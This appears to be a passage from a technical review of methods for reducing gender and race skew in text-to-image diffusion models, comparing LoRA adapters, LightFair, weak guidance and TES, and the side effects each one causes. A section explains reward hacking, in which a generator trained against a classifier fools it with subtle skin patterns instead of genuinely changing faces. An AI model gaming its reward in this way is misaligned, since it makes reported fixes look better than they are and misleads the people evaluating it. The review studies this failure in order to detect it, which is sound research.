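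This figure counts every decrease in balance, however small, so it doesn't show that nearly a third of corrections do real harm. Even if correcting one attribute had no effect on another, random differences between batches could make the other look less balanced up to half the time. The result fits better with corrections helping other attributes more often than they hurt them. The number of large decreases would be more informative, but Shukla and colleagues don't report it.

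They also tried to predict the side effects before making any correction. Their tool, which *BiasConnect* (2025) introduced, works as follows:

1. It generates 48 images from a neutral prompt, such as one for a musician, and 48 from each version that names a group, such as "male musician" and "female musician".
2. A model that answers questions about images labels the age, clothing and other attributes in each one.
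3. The tool pools the male and female images in equal numbers to imitate a gender correction.
4. It measures how far each attribute is from its target in the original images and in the pooled ones. The difference is the intersectional sensitivity, which is positive if the correction would help and negative if it would hurt.

For athletes, balancing ethnicity had a sensitivity of −0.40 for gender, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. For librarians in Stable Diffusion 3.5, balancing clothing had a sensitivity of +0.31 for emotion, because librarians in informal clothes looked happier. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual effects of ITI-GEN, so they accounted for about 42% of the variation. Shukla and colleagues did not test a LoRA adapter, which may cause different side effects.

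Labeling errors can distort these results. When the researchers randomly changed 5% of the answers, the sensitivities changed by 10%, and when they changed 10%, the sensitivities changed by 17%. A small side effect could therefore come from the labels rather than the images.

Whether a side effect counts as harm also depends on the target. For programmers drawn by the Kandinsky generator, making clothing more varied had a sensitivity of +0.88 when the target was an equal split between formal and informal clothes. When Shukla and colleagues instead took the target from 48 real photographs, the sensitivity was −0.79, because most of the real programmers dressed informally.

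Human labels confirm that correcting one attribute can greatly change another. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two people labeled 600 images from the original model and 600 from a corrected version. Correcting ethnicity for firefighters lowered the share of young people from 68.5% to 26.5%. Correcting gender for nurses raised the share of elderly people from almost none to 33.5%. The paper describes these changes as increased diversity, which is clearly true of the nurses. For firefighters, the correction may have replaced a skew towards young people with one towards older people.

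Balancing several attributes at once seems harder for some methods than for others. *DebiasPI* (2025), which works through prompts, reports more remaining bias when balancing gender and race together than when balancing either alone. Shen and colleagues' joint adapter scored lower than their single-attribute adapters, although its training also differed in other ways. *LightFair* reports good results from switching on a gender adapter and a race adapter at the same time. If this worked in general, users could choose which attributes to correct, but each adapter would have been trained without accounting for the other's side effects.

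### Changes to the background and to pictures without people

Park and colleagues tested Shen and colleagues' adapters on 36 occupations, with prompts such as "headshot of carpenter". They cut the person out of each image and compared the rest with the base model's image from the same seed. They report the difference as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for more similar images. Converted to brightness, their results mean that a typical background pixel differed by about 7% of the full range with the gender adapter and 11% with the race adapter. When the prompt also named a place, such as a workshop, the differences were about 11% and 15%.

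The backgrounds therefore changed, especially with the race adapter, even though the training penalized such changes. We can't tell from pixel differences whether the new backgrounds are stereotyped. For example, a workshop might look shabbier whenever the carpenter is Black, or it might just have a different window.

They also used 14,926 captions of photographs without people to check whether the adapters alter unrelated pictures. They measured the change with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is 0 when two collections of images have the same statistics. The distance from the base model's images was 1.9 for the gender adapter, 4.1 for the race adapter and 4.3 for the joint one. For UCE, which rewrites the cross-attention weights, it was between 5.2 and 11.7. The LoRA adapters had a small effect on pictures without people, and correcting race again had a larger side effect than correcting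 gender.

### Where the adapter sits

Shen and colleagues compared four places to train the gender correction. They trained a soft prompt, which is five vectors placed before the user's prompt, in the first case and a rank-50 LoRA adapter in the other three. The last two columns measure how similar the images are to the base model's images from the same noise, where 1 means identical.

| Trained part | Gender score | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
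|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The scores of 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24 are too close to rank. Each has a standard error of about 0.02, so a different set of occupations could easily reverse the order. Training the text encoder and the U-Net together probably reduced the skew further. A balanced generator would score about 0.10 with this many images, so the excess was 0.07 for joint training, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the other three.

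Shen and colleagues recommend training the soft prompt or the text encoder rather than the U-Net, even though adapting the U-Net alone gave the same gender score with much less change to the images. When they looked at the faces from the U-Net adapter, the skin often had an unnatural texture, and the classifier sometimes labeled a face as one gender when it looked like the other to the lead author.

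The high similarity may be a sign of the second problem. Concept Algebra and UCE had CLIP similarities of 0.84 and 0.83, but they corrected gender much less, lowering the score only to 0.47 and 0.59. The U-Net adapter supposedly turned many men into women while staying even closer to the base model's images. It could have edited faces very precisely, which would be ideal, or it could have left some men looking like men and changed only the details that the classifier responds to.

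An adapter on the text encoder has less freedom to do this. It can change the prompt's vectors, but the original U-Net still generates the image, so the easiest way to get a face that the classifier labels as female is to make the vectors describe a woman. An adapter on the U-Net changes how the image is generated and can add fine patterns to the skin directly. Shen and colleagues give much the same explanation but don't test it. They also don't report how often the mismatches occurred, so we don't have an error rate, and the lead author could see the classifier's labels in the published examples. The mismatches are still a good reason to have other people label the faces.

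### Why training against a classifier invites false successes

The training uses only the classifier's probabilities and has no direct measure of how a person would see the face. Suppose the classifier assigns a face a 70% probability of being male, and the training target is female. The loss is 1.20. If the probability of male falls to 10%, the loss falls to 0.11, whether the picture now shows a woman or the same man with a pattern on his cheeks that the classifier associates with women.

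Such patterns exist because classifiers can respond to details that people ignore. In an adversarial attack, someone uses the gradient, which measures how a classifier's output depends on each pixel, to find a tiny and often invisible change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Shen and colleagues' training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the adapter, so it can find similar weaknesses unintentionally. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this comparison for image models trained to score highly on a scoring model, and shows a case in which the target score rose while other measures and the pictures themselves got worse.

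The losses that preserve the image could even encourage this. Turning a man into a woman makes the image less similar to the base model's, which adds to the total loss even with the reduced penalty for faces that should change. A faint change in skin texture adds much less, so if both changes satisfy the classifier, the faint one has the lower total loss. The loss for realistic faces doesn't prevent this either, because a man's face with slightly odd skin can still closely resemble a photograph of a real man.

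This problem, called reward hacking, is common in training image generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it with a wide range of rewards. The models got high scores for unrealistic images full of visual errors. The paper also cites a hypothesis that methods with direct access to the reward's gradient, such as the one Shen and colleagues used, are more prone to reward hacking. According to *GARDO* (2025), typical examples include extreme color saturation and visual noise. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a model rewarded only for drawing the requested objects often simplified the scene or left out the background.

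The usual remedy is to penalize the tuned model for moving too far from the base model. This prevents the worst cases, but it also slows the intended improvement. *Explicit Critic Guidance* got better results by training on several rewards at once, because a trick that raises one score may lower another. None of these three papers studied gender or race classifiers, so they show that the mechanism is common but not how much it affects a bias score.

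### Why a second classifier is only a partial safeguard

Shen and colleagues use separate classifiers for evaluation, which offers some protection against such tricks. But patterns that fool one image classifier often fool another, especially if both were trained on similar photographs.

Suppose that 100 images of mechanics show 70 men and 30 women, and that ten of the men have a skin texture that both classifiers read as female. Both would count 60 men and 40 women and report a gender score of 0.20, when the true score is 0.40. Because they agree, the wrong score would seem to be confirmed. In the real experiment, the evaluation classifier gave the U-Net adapter practically the same score as the text-encoder adapter, and only a person looking at the faces noticed the difference.

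Results from a judge that differs more from the training classifier are better evidence. Park and colleagues used CLIP to compare each face with the phrases "a woman" and "a man". The text-encoder adapter lowered the average gender gap from 0.71 to 0.48 on their short prompts and to 0.56 on prompts that named a place. Luo and colleagues used a model that reads both images and text, and scored how closely the groups matched population or workforce statistics. Shen and colleagues' method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 86.6 to 92.3 out of 100. False patterns in the faces are unlikely to have produced all of these improvements, so most of the text-encoder adapter's correction is probably real.

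Neither judge is ideal. Luo and colleagues checked several candidates against human labels on 1,000 generated images. CLIP got gender right 87% of the time, race 71% and age only 38%. The model they chose got 100%, 99% and 95%, but they had fine-tuned it on FairFace, the dataset that Shen and colleagues used to train their race and joint classifiers. The more accurate judge is therefore also more likely than CLIP to share a weakness with the classifiers used in training. High accuracy on ordinary images also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on images from a model trained to change a classifier's output.

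### Blended faces, noisy cartoons and celebrities

The text-encoder adapter also had visible side effects. Shen and colleagues noticed blended faces after training on four kinds of prompt at once. For example, some salespeople looked male but had hairstyles more typical of women, a few violinists looked male but wore women's clothes, and one social service specialist had a male face with pink lipstick.

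Some real people have a mix of typically male and female features, so pictures of such people aren't necessarily errors. They are a problem if the model generates them in place of women. A classifier that relies on hair or lipstick might count these people as women, and the bias score would improve even though the pictures showed no more women than before. The adapter changes the prompt's vectors in the same way for every image, so some faces may end up halfway between the two groups. The loss discourages such faces but doesn't rule them out. It is still about 0.69 when the classifier gives each group a probability of 50%. Letting human labelers answer "unclear" would show whether these faces had become more common.

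Shen and colleagues noticed some flaws in the joint adapter's images for the 19 user prompts. One picture of the wrestler John Cena had unnatural skin, some cartoons, including one of the character Squidward, had more noise, and the rapper Snoop Dogg seemed less recognizable. Names go through the same text encoder as occupations, so a correction meant for occupations can also affect images of celebrities.

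These observations are the lead author's impressions of six images per prompt, and the base model also sometimes produces unnatural pictures. By the automatic measures, the side effects seem modest. The match between image and prompt was 0.39 for both the joint adapter and the base model. Similarity to the base model's images fell from 0.77 for the gender adapter to 0.67 for the joint one, but some of that drop is unavoidable when more faces have to change. For celebrities, a face-recognition model could compare both models' pictures with real photographs, which would be more reliable than one person's impression.

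### Prompts that name a group

After a bias correction, a model should produce balanced results for "a doctor" but still produce a woman for "a female doctor". Shen and colleagues trained their main adapters only on neutral prompts, so they never directly checked during training whether the model still followed words such as "female".

The evidence that the joint adapter still follows a gender stated in the prompt is encouraging but limited. It still generated women for "A beautiful painting of woman", but that prompt is an easy case because it fits the model's existing associations. "A female mechanic" or "a male nurse" would be a harder test, and the paper doesn't report results for prompts like these.

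Correcting bias in the text encoder can also erase a gender that the prompt specifies. *SANER* (2024) tested an older approach that projects gender directions out of CLIP's vectors. With this correction, Stable Diffusion produced men for the prompt "A photo of a female doctor", because the projection had also removed the information in the word "female". SANER's own method corrected neutral prompts and still gave the requested gender every time, so correcting the text encoder doesn't have to remove this information. LoRA training doesn't deliberately remove a gender direction, so it may be less likely to cause the problem, but this would need to be tested.

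Luo and colleagues have a suitable test. Their prompts combine an occupation, relationship or personal trait with a named gender, race or age group, and the score is the percentage of images that match the prompt. They ran it on eight uncorrected models but give no results for the corrected ones. The uncorrected models already had trouble with some combinations. For example, they could generate a white husband with an East Asian wife but not an East Asian husband with a white wife. A test of an adapter therefore has to include the base model, or researchers could mistake existing failures for effects of the adapter.

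Prompts that specify gender could also reveal a benefit. If the base model often fails to draw female mechanics, an adapter that has learned to draw them for the neutral prompt might follow "a female mechanic" more reliably. The adapter might also overcorrect, pushing "a male mechanic" towards women because it mostly learned to add women to prompts about mechanics.

### How much damage fixing one defect can do

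In *Focus-N-Fix*, Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured side effects with far more human judgments than the studies of bias used. They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop it from making sexualized images in response to innocent prompts, such as one for a statue of a mermaid. Like Shen and colleagues, they used a classifier's gradient in training.

They compared ordinary training of this kind, called DRaFT, with a version that protects most of the picture. In the protected version, a map of the classifier's sensitivity marks the problem area in the base model's image, and training penalizes any change outside it:

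objective = reward − β × (size of the change outside the problem area)

A larger β gives more protection. The map is needed only during training, so the finished model runs normally. For each of 100 prompts, 11 people compared the new image with the base model's. The researchers counted the new image as better or worse only if the votes differed by a clear margin.

| Method | Less sexualized | More sexualized | Worse match to the prompt or more visual errors |
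|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (DRaFT) | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Protected training (Focus-N-Fix) | 69% | 1% | 26% |

With ordinary training, side effects were almost as common as improvements. In one example, the model replaced the subject of the picture instead of correcting it. Protecting the rest of the image halved the number of prompts with side effects and made the intended correction more reliable.

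The last column overstates the net damage because it leaves out images that improved in those respects. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings for prompt match averaged −0.15 with ordinary training and 0.00 with protected training. Ratings for visual errors averaged −0.10 and 0.04. Protected training caused no average loss on either measure, although some images still got worse.

Xing and colleagues also checked for damage on unrelated requests with 1,632 prompts testing skills such as placing objects correctly. Images from ordinary training matched the prompts less well than those from protected training in several categories, including perspective and basic prompts. An adapter that seems to fix one narrow defect can therefore weaken unrelated abilities.

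We can't apply these percentages directly to gender or race, because Xing and colleagues chose prompts on which the base model failed and truncated the gradient to the last two denoising steps. Shen and colleagues' training also partly protects the background by penalizing changes outside the face more heavily than changes to the face. But this wouldn't prevent false successes like those of the U-Net adapter, because the misleading details are on the face, where training has to allow changes.

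## LightFair and the case for correcting bias without training

Shen and colleagues train their adapters using an attribute classifier and a gradient that runs back through every denoising step. The classifier can lead to false successes, and the gradient makes training slow. *LightFair*, which Boyu Han and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, uses neither. It still trains a LoRA adapter on the text encoder, but by measuring distances between vectors. Other researchers argue that no training is needed.

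### Placing a prompt midway between groups

CLIP turns texts and images into vectors in the same space, so a program can measure how close a prompt is to a set of pictures. Han's group found that the vector for "CEO" lies closer to images of men and the vector for "nurse" closer to images of women. They then generated 500 images for each of 80 occupations. Occupations with a larger gap between their distances to images of men and women tended to produce more skewed images, although the researchers don't report a correlation.

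Training moves the neutral prompt's vector until it is equally close to each group. For a doctor, each round has four steps:

1. The current model generates 50 images for each group from prompts that name it, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor".
2. A filter highlights the person in each picture, so that the background counts for less.
3. CLIP turns the pictures into vectors, and the program averages them to get a center for each group.
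4. The program adjusts the adapter to reduce a sum of three losses.

Let t be the neutral prompt's vector, tᵢ the vector for the prompt that names group i, mᵢ that group's center, and m the average of the centers. The cosine similarity s is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The losses are:

distance loss = standard deviation of s(t, mᵢ) across groups

quality loss = standard deviation of s(tᵢ, mᵢ) across groups

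regularizer = 1 − s(t, m)

total = distance loss + quality loss + 0.1 × regularizer

If "doctor" has a similarity of 0.26 to the male center and 0.22 to the female one, the distance loss is 0.02. The loss is zero when the two similarities are equal. The quality loss pushes pictures of female doctors to match "female doctor" as closely as pictures of male doctors match "male doctor". The regularizer is included because many points are equally far from both centers, including points that have nothing to do with doctors.

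The gradient never passes through the U-Net, so it can't explode there, and training involves no attribute classifier that a face could fool.

### Does equal distance give equal frequency?

The case for the distance loss rests on a theorem: under three assumptions, the model draws all groups equally often exactly when the prompt is equally far from all of them. The first assumption gives the probability of each group as

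P(group i | prompt) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ² / 2σ²)

where dᵢ is the distance from the prompt to group i and σ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. If the squared distances are 1.0 for men and 1.5 for women, and σ² is 0.25, the model draws 73% men. If the distances are equal, the formula gives 50% each.

The argument depends mostly on this assumption that distance determines frequency. The formula comes from a technique for plotting data, and nothing guarantees that a U-Net follows it. If the U-Net is itself biased towards male doctors, a prompt exactly midway between the groups will still produce more men. The same σ also has to apply to every group. And CLIP measures similarity with a single summary vector for each prompt, whereas the U-Net receives a list of vectors.

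The second assumption is that the model always draws what the prompt asks for. The third is that group and occupation are statistically independent, which is false wherever there is a stereotype. The researchers reply that independence holds in their training images, because they generate equal numbers for each group. They also prove a weaker version of their result for small departures from independence. If being a doctor changes a group's probability by at most 1%, equal distances would leave a split no worse than about 50.5 to 49.5. But we can't infer from balanced training images how the U-Net treats a neutral prompt.

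The experiments give the theorem limited support. With the distance loss alone, the gender score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. Adding the other two losses lowered it to 0.45, and adding the foreground filter lowered it to 0.34. The researchers attribute the weak result to overfitting. They don't report how equal the distances became, so we can't tell whether training left them unequal or equalized them without balancing the images.

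### LightFair's results and cost

The main test used six occupations (doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher) in the template "Photo portrait of a {occupation}, a person", with 100 images per prompt and five repeats. Race here means White, Black or Asian. The table shows average bias scores before and after tuning.

| Attribute | Groups | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Perfectly balanced generator |
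|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.73 to 0.30 | 0.85 to 0.33 | about 0.08 |
| Race | 3 | 0.54 to 0.18 | 0.63 to 0.40 | about 0.07 |
| Gender and race combined | 6 | 0.29 to 0.14 | 0.32 to 0.23 | about 0.05 |

For age, the score on version 1.5 fell from 0.65 to 0.34. All of these reductions are real, but some bias remains. A gender score of 0.30 corresponds to a 65 to 35 split. On version 2.1, a race score of 0.40 could mean that one group still makes up 73% of the images.

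The combined row shows results with the gender and race adapters switched on together. This changed the images much more than either adapter did alone. On version 1.5, CLIP similarity to the base model's images was 0.63 with both adapters, compared with 0.80 for gender and 0.86 for race.

In the same test, Shen and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gender and 0.20 for race on version 1.5. LightFair's lead of 0.08 for gender is about as large as the variation between repeats, and its lead of 0.02 for race is smaller. Thirty people who rated the images saw a clearer difference. On average, they gave LightFair 4.3 out of 5 for fairness, Shen and colleagues' method 3.2 and the base model 1.9, although their individual ratings agreed only slightly.

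The test may also favor LightFair by scoring the adapter on occupations it was trained on. The published training algorithm takes a single occupation as input, and the paper lists no training occupations apart from the six in the test. The test on more complex prompts doesn't rule this out, because its 30 web captions feature the same six occupations. The table shows the gender scores and how far each one fell.

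| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.73 to 0.30 (59%) | 0.85 to 0.33 (61%) |
| 30 captions | 0.61 to 0.48 (21%) | 0.46 to 0.34 (26%) |
| Two people | 0.35 to 0.13 (63%) | 0.65 to 0.54 (17%) |
| Three people | 0.46 to 0.30 (35%) | 0.70 to 0.62 (11%) |

The correction is well under half as strong on captions as on the template, although the researchers call the method equally effective across diverse prompts. Shen and colleagues' adapter was also weaker on captions. Some of these captions are poor tests of gender bias, such as one about an artist's two hands making a pot.

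*LightFair* claims the best debiasing "at just 1/4 of the training burden". Its table of training times and parameter counts suggests an even larger saving over Shen and colleagues' method, with 2.4 seconds per training iteration against 14.4, and 3.7 million trained parameters against 18.3 million. But the 2.4 seconds probably excludes much of the work, because each round needs 50 new images per group, and one ordinary image takes about three seconds on the type of graphics card the researchers used. At 160 rounds, a gender correction for one occupation needs 16,000 images, while Shen and colleagues generated about 240,000 for 1,000 occupations. LightFair's images take less computation to learn from because no gradient passes through them, but the total saving is unclear.

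### The case against fine-tuning

In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Kim, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University and Stability AI object that fine-tuning is expensive and can make the model worse at drawing everything else. They argue that companies deploying image generators care most about quality and are therefore unlikely to adopt such a correction. They also doubt that training is necessary, because the base model can already draw the people it tends to leave out.

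Their evidence comes from what they call a mode test. They prompted the model for images of female CEOs, added noise to return the images to the starting point of denoising, and denoised them again with the neutral prompt "A photo of a CEO". This produced more women than starting from ordinary random noise. They conclude that the noise patterns that lead to women cluster in "minority regions". A correction could then steer the model towards these regions without changing its weights.

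Simply weakening the prompt's influence also reduces the skew, but the images then match the prompt less well. Kim and colleagues' solution, weak guidance, picks a gender at random for each image and adds a small push towards it:

new vectors = c + m ⊙ (φ("female") − φ(""))

Here c is the prompt's list of vectors, φ is the text encoder, and φ("") is its output for an empty prompt. The mask m is 1 from the end-of-text marker onwards and 0 before it, so the vectors for the user's words stay the same. When the researchers added the push at every position, prompts that asked for a man produced mostly women.

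They compared this with several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Shen and colleagues' published text-encoder adapter and Fair Diffusion, an earlier training-free method from Friedrich and colleagues. The first test used the prompt "A photo of a {profession}" with eight professions for which the model exaggerates the skew of its training data. The second test used 35 professions and five other templates, such as "a {profession} laughing". The table converts the published shares into gender bias scores.

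| Method | 8 professions, main template | 35 professions, other templates | Men drawn for "a male nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.81 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Shen and colleagues' adapter | 0.53 | 0.48 | 93% |
| Weak guidance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 90% |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.33 | 0.27 | 40% |

Weak guidance clearly beats the adapter in the first test, and 40 people who counted men and women in the images confirmed that it reduces the skew. In the second test, weak guidance barely lowers the score, while the adapter lowers it by about a quarter. The true scores in the second test are probably somewhat higher for every method, because the published shares pool five templates and opposite skews can cancel. But pooling is unlikely to explain why weak guidance scores almost the same as the base model.

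The last column also helps answer a question that Shen and colleagues left open. Their adapter mostly generates the gender stated in the prompt, even when that gender goes against the stereotype, though it drew men in only 86% of "male teacher" images, compared with 96% for the base model. Fair Diffusion has the best bias scores in the table partly because it overrides what the user asked for.

The objection about quality has some support. Kim and colleagues generated images for 30,000 captions of ordinary photographs. The average score for how well images matched their captions was 26.4 for the base model, 26.6 for weak guidance and 25.6 for Shen and colleagues' adapter. A measure of distance from real photographs rose from 0.53 for the base model to 0.78 with the adapter, and fell to 0.51 with weak guidance. This comparison didn't include LightFair, whose developers checked only 16 unrelated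 prompts.

### Steering each image as it forms

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (July 2026) describes a newer method, Text Embedding Steering (TES), which adjusts the prompt's vectors while the image forms. At each step within a chosen window, TES estimates what the finished picture will look like and uses CLIP to compare that estimate with phrases such as "a male person" and "a female person". It then changes the vectors to bring the picture closer to its assigned group, with penalties for losing the occupation or moving too far from the original prompt.

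Its scores are lower than LightFair's on the same six occupations:

| Model and attribute | Base model | LightFair | TES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, race | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, gender | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, race | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The first two columns of scores match the LightFair paper exactly, including the variation between repeats, so the TES researchers probably copied them rather than running LightFair themselves.

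TES also benefits from working on a batch of images, which ordinary users may not have. Before the main run, it makes a quick preview of each image, ranks the previews from most male to most female, and assigns half to each gender. The assignments are therefore balanced by design, and the score mostly measures how reliably the steering produces the assigned gender. For a single image, the program would have to choose the gender some other way.

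The TES paper's claim that its method works on a new template is weaker than it looks. The gender score with "a photo of a {profession}" was low, at 0.19, but the base model's results in that comparison, labeled as version 2.1, are identical to those for version 1.5 on the main template. We therefore don't know how large the improvement was.

The main argument for adapters here is that they need less time and memory per image. On one graphics card, TES took 37.3 seconds per image instead of 3.2, and used nearly three times as much memory. An adapter on the text encoder adds almost no time or memory, and merging it into the weights removes even that overhead. Shen and colleagues' training took about 384 GPU-hours. TES's extra 34 seconds per image would add up to that after roughly 40,000 images, ignoring differences between the graphics cards. A popular service would therefore use much less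 GPU time by training once.

This argument doesn't favor the adapter over weak guidance, which also adds almost no overhead per image. The better argument in that comparison is that the adapter still reduced the skew on the 35 professions and the five other templates.

### When does the model settle on a gender?

LightFair says that a generated person's gender and race emerge late in denoising, but TES says that the early steps largely determine them. The timing matters because changing the prompt's vectors can't help once these attributes are fixed.

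LightFair starts with a proof that denoising recovers low spatial frequencies, which are broad shapes, before high ones, which are fine detail. This happens because most of the power in natural images is in the low frequencies, whereas noise has equal power at all of them. The paper then treats occupation as broad information and gender as detail. That step isn't part of the proof, and it is questionable because skin tone and long hair cover large areas of a portrait, while a stethoscope can be quite small.

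They also looked at unfinished pictures of doctors, and could hardly tell the doctors' gender when 70% of the denoising steps remained. But a picture can already be on course to show a woman before her gender is visible.

LightFair's test of timing suggests that this happens. To protect the picture's layout, the method starts with the original text encoder and switches to the tuned one later. Switching within the first quarter of denoising reduced the skew, but switching later left the images about as skewed as the base model's. The researchers' explanation is that the attributes have already formed by then and are hard to reverse. They recommend switching after exactly a quarter of the steps.

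TES adjusts the vectors between 10% and 50% of the way through, so the two methods overlap from 25% to 50% despite their opposite descriptions. In the TES experiments, later adjustments mostly changed local details.

Very early changes may not be enough either. TES makes one correction after 5% of the steps, which on its own lowered the gender score only from 0.82 to 0.81. The later adjustments alone lowered it to 0.29. The first correction is deliberately weak, and CLIP gets little information from an image that is almost pure noise, so these results don't show that gender is still undecided at 5%.

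In a more direct experiment, Kim and colleagues began denoising with a prompt that named the rarer gender, then switched to the neutral prompt for the remaining steps. The longer they used the first prompt, the more images showed that gender. Even a short start with the first prompt had an effect, so gender is not decided only at the end. The gradual rise also suggests that gender is not settled at the same step in every image.

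The evidence best fits the view that gender is mostly decided in the first half of denoising, often in the first quarter, even though it becomes visible late. If so, training only the last few steps would be a poor way to correct gender bias. To time this more precisely, researchers could switch the prompt from "female doctor" to "male doctor" at each possible step, using the same starting noise, and count how many pictures still show women.

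### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, both released in 2022. LightFair reports one small test on a version that replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network newer generators use. The gender score fell only from 0.33 to 0.29, and the paper describes the evaluation as preliminary.

Kim and colleagues tested weak guidance on more models, using their eight professions. When their results are converted to bias scores, the average falls from 0.89 to 0.72 on Stable Diffusion 2, from 0.73 to 0.48 on SDXL and from 0.96 to 0.70 on Stable Diffusion 3. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the three, started with the strongest skew. Despite the lower averages, weak guidance failed for some professions. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised the share of women among CEOs from 0% to 26%, but the share of men among nurses only from 0% to 0.1%.

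Onoda and colleagues and *HoloFair* tested LoRA corrections on newer models, but those corrections used reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how well the methods of Shen and colleagues or LightFair would work on those models. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: two versions of CLIP and a large language model called T5. If only one encoder had an adapter, the other two would still pass on the old associations. LightFair's distances between texts and images also have no direct equivalent in T5, which was trained only on text.

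## What further fine-tuning does to bias and to its correction

People often fine-tune a downloaded image generator to draw in a particular style or to show a particular person or product. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 9,948 complete models and 221,304 adapters on CivitAI, a website where users share them. This fine-tuning could change a model's demographic skew or weaken an earlier correction of it.

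### Bias in community models

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, compared 103 models from Hugging Face, another sharing site. They concluded that models tuned for art or animation are more biased than general-purpose and photorealistic ones. But they use "bias" in a much broader sense than gender or race skew. Their prompts name 100 random objects, such as an apple, and each model draws every object three times. They then measure:

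- distribution bias: whether a few objects that nobody asked for keep appearing in the images
- hallucination: how poorly the objects in an image match those in the prompt
- miss rate: how often a classifier fails to recognize the requested object

They combine the three into one score, which is higher (less negative) for more biased models. The medians below are calculated from their full list of results.

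| Kind of model | Number | Mean score | Median score | Mean miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 27 | −1.60 | −1.64 | 0.2% |
| Photorealistic | 33 | −1.59 | −1.57 | 0.04% |
| Art | 10 | −1.16 | −1.45 | 5.4% |
| Animation | 33 | −1.15 | −1.54 | 8.3% |

A few extreme models cause most of the difference between the means. The median animation model scores almost the same as the median photorealistic one. The most extreme model missed the requested object in 79% of its images, which is expected because it was built to generate character skins for the game Minecraft. The least biased of all 103 models, Inkpunk Diffusion, is also an art model. Distribution bias, the measure closest to demographic skew, barely differs between the four kinds of model.

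The comparison doesn't pair tuned models with their bases, so it can't show what fine-tuning does to one model. The general-purpose group includes Juggernaut XL, a community model fine-tuned from SDXL, while SDXL itself counts as photorealistic. Picking out pairs from the list wouldn't help much, because individual scores vary a lot. Two uploads that both appear to be Realistic Vision 5.1 scored −1.61 and −1.15, a difference as large as the one between the means for photorealism and animation.

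Wagner and Cetinic compared the ten most downloaded complete models on CivitAI with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the likely bases of most of the ten. They gave every model the prompts "woman" and "man" and the same starting noise. The models mostly generated women nude and often generated men in professional clothes, and this contrast was stronger in the CivitAI models than in the two base models.

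Two prompts can only illustrate the problem. Because both name a gender, they also can't show which gender a model favors. But the experiment reveals a kind of change that a bias score would not measure, since a model can draw equal numbers of men and women and still sexualize the women.

Part of the cause may be the captions on the training pictures, which people who train adapters often generate with software. Among the popular adapters whose captioning software Wagner and Cetinic could identify, more than 70% had captions based on Danbooru, an anime image site whose labels include many sexual terms.

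### Fine-tuning a single model

Comparisons of a single model before and after fine-tuning give different results depending on the training. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four ways. Three used 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto to train either all the weights, a LoRA adapter, or a related adapter called DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The fourth, DreamBooth, teaches a model one particular object or pet from three to five pictures. The researchers measured gender balance by generating 30 images for each of six professions and using CLIP to label them.

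Fine-tuning changed the average very little, from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.78. He and colleagues define these figures as distances from an even split, where 0 is perfect balance. But in a model they had corrected to draw equal numbers of men and women, the figures cluster around 0.5, so they look more like one gender's share of the images. If they are shares, the average bias score was 0.58 before fine-tuning and between 0.43 and 0.59 afterwards. With so few images, chance could explain even the largest change. CLIP may also be less reliable on anime faces than on photographs.

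Fine-tuning a model to make better-looking pictures can have a much larger effect. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one video generator with three reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pictures to predict which one they would prefer. The prompts described a person of a given ethnicity doing something, such as baking, without mentioning gender.

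| Training | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Reward model HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| Reward model HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| Reward model PickScore | 69% |

HPSv2.0 gave higher scores to pictures of men, and the other two gave slightly higher scores to pictures of women. To test whether these preferences caused the changes, Cai and colleagues trained two more reward models, one to favor men and one to favor women. Fine-tuning with the first raised the share of men to 98%, and fine-tuning with the second lowered it to 65%.

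Reward models can change how people look even when nobody fine-tunes the generator. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used them to adjust only the starting noise. With two of the reward models, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White after the adjustment, although the prompts didn't mention race.

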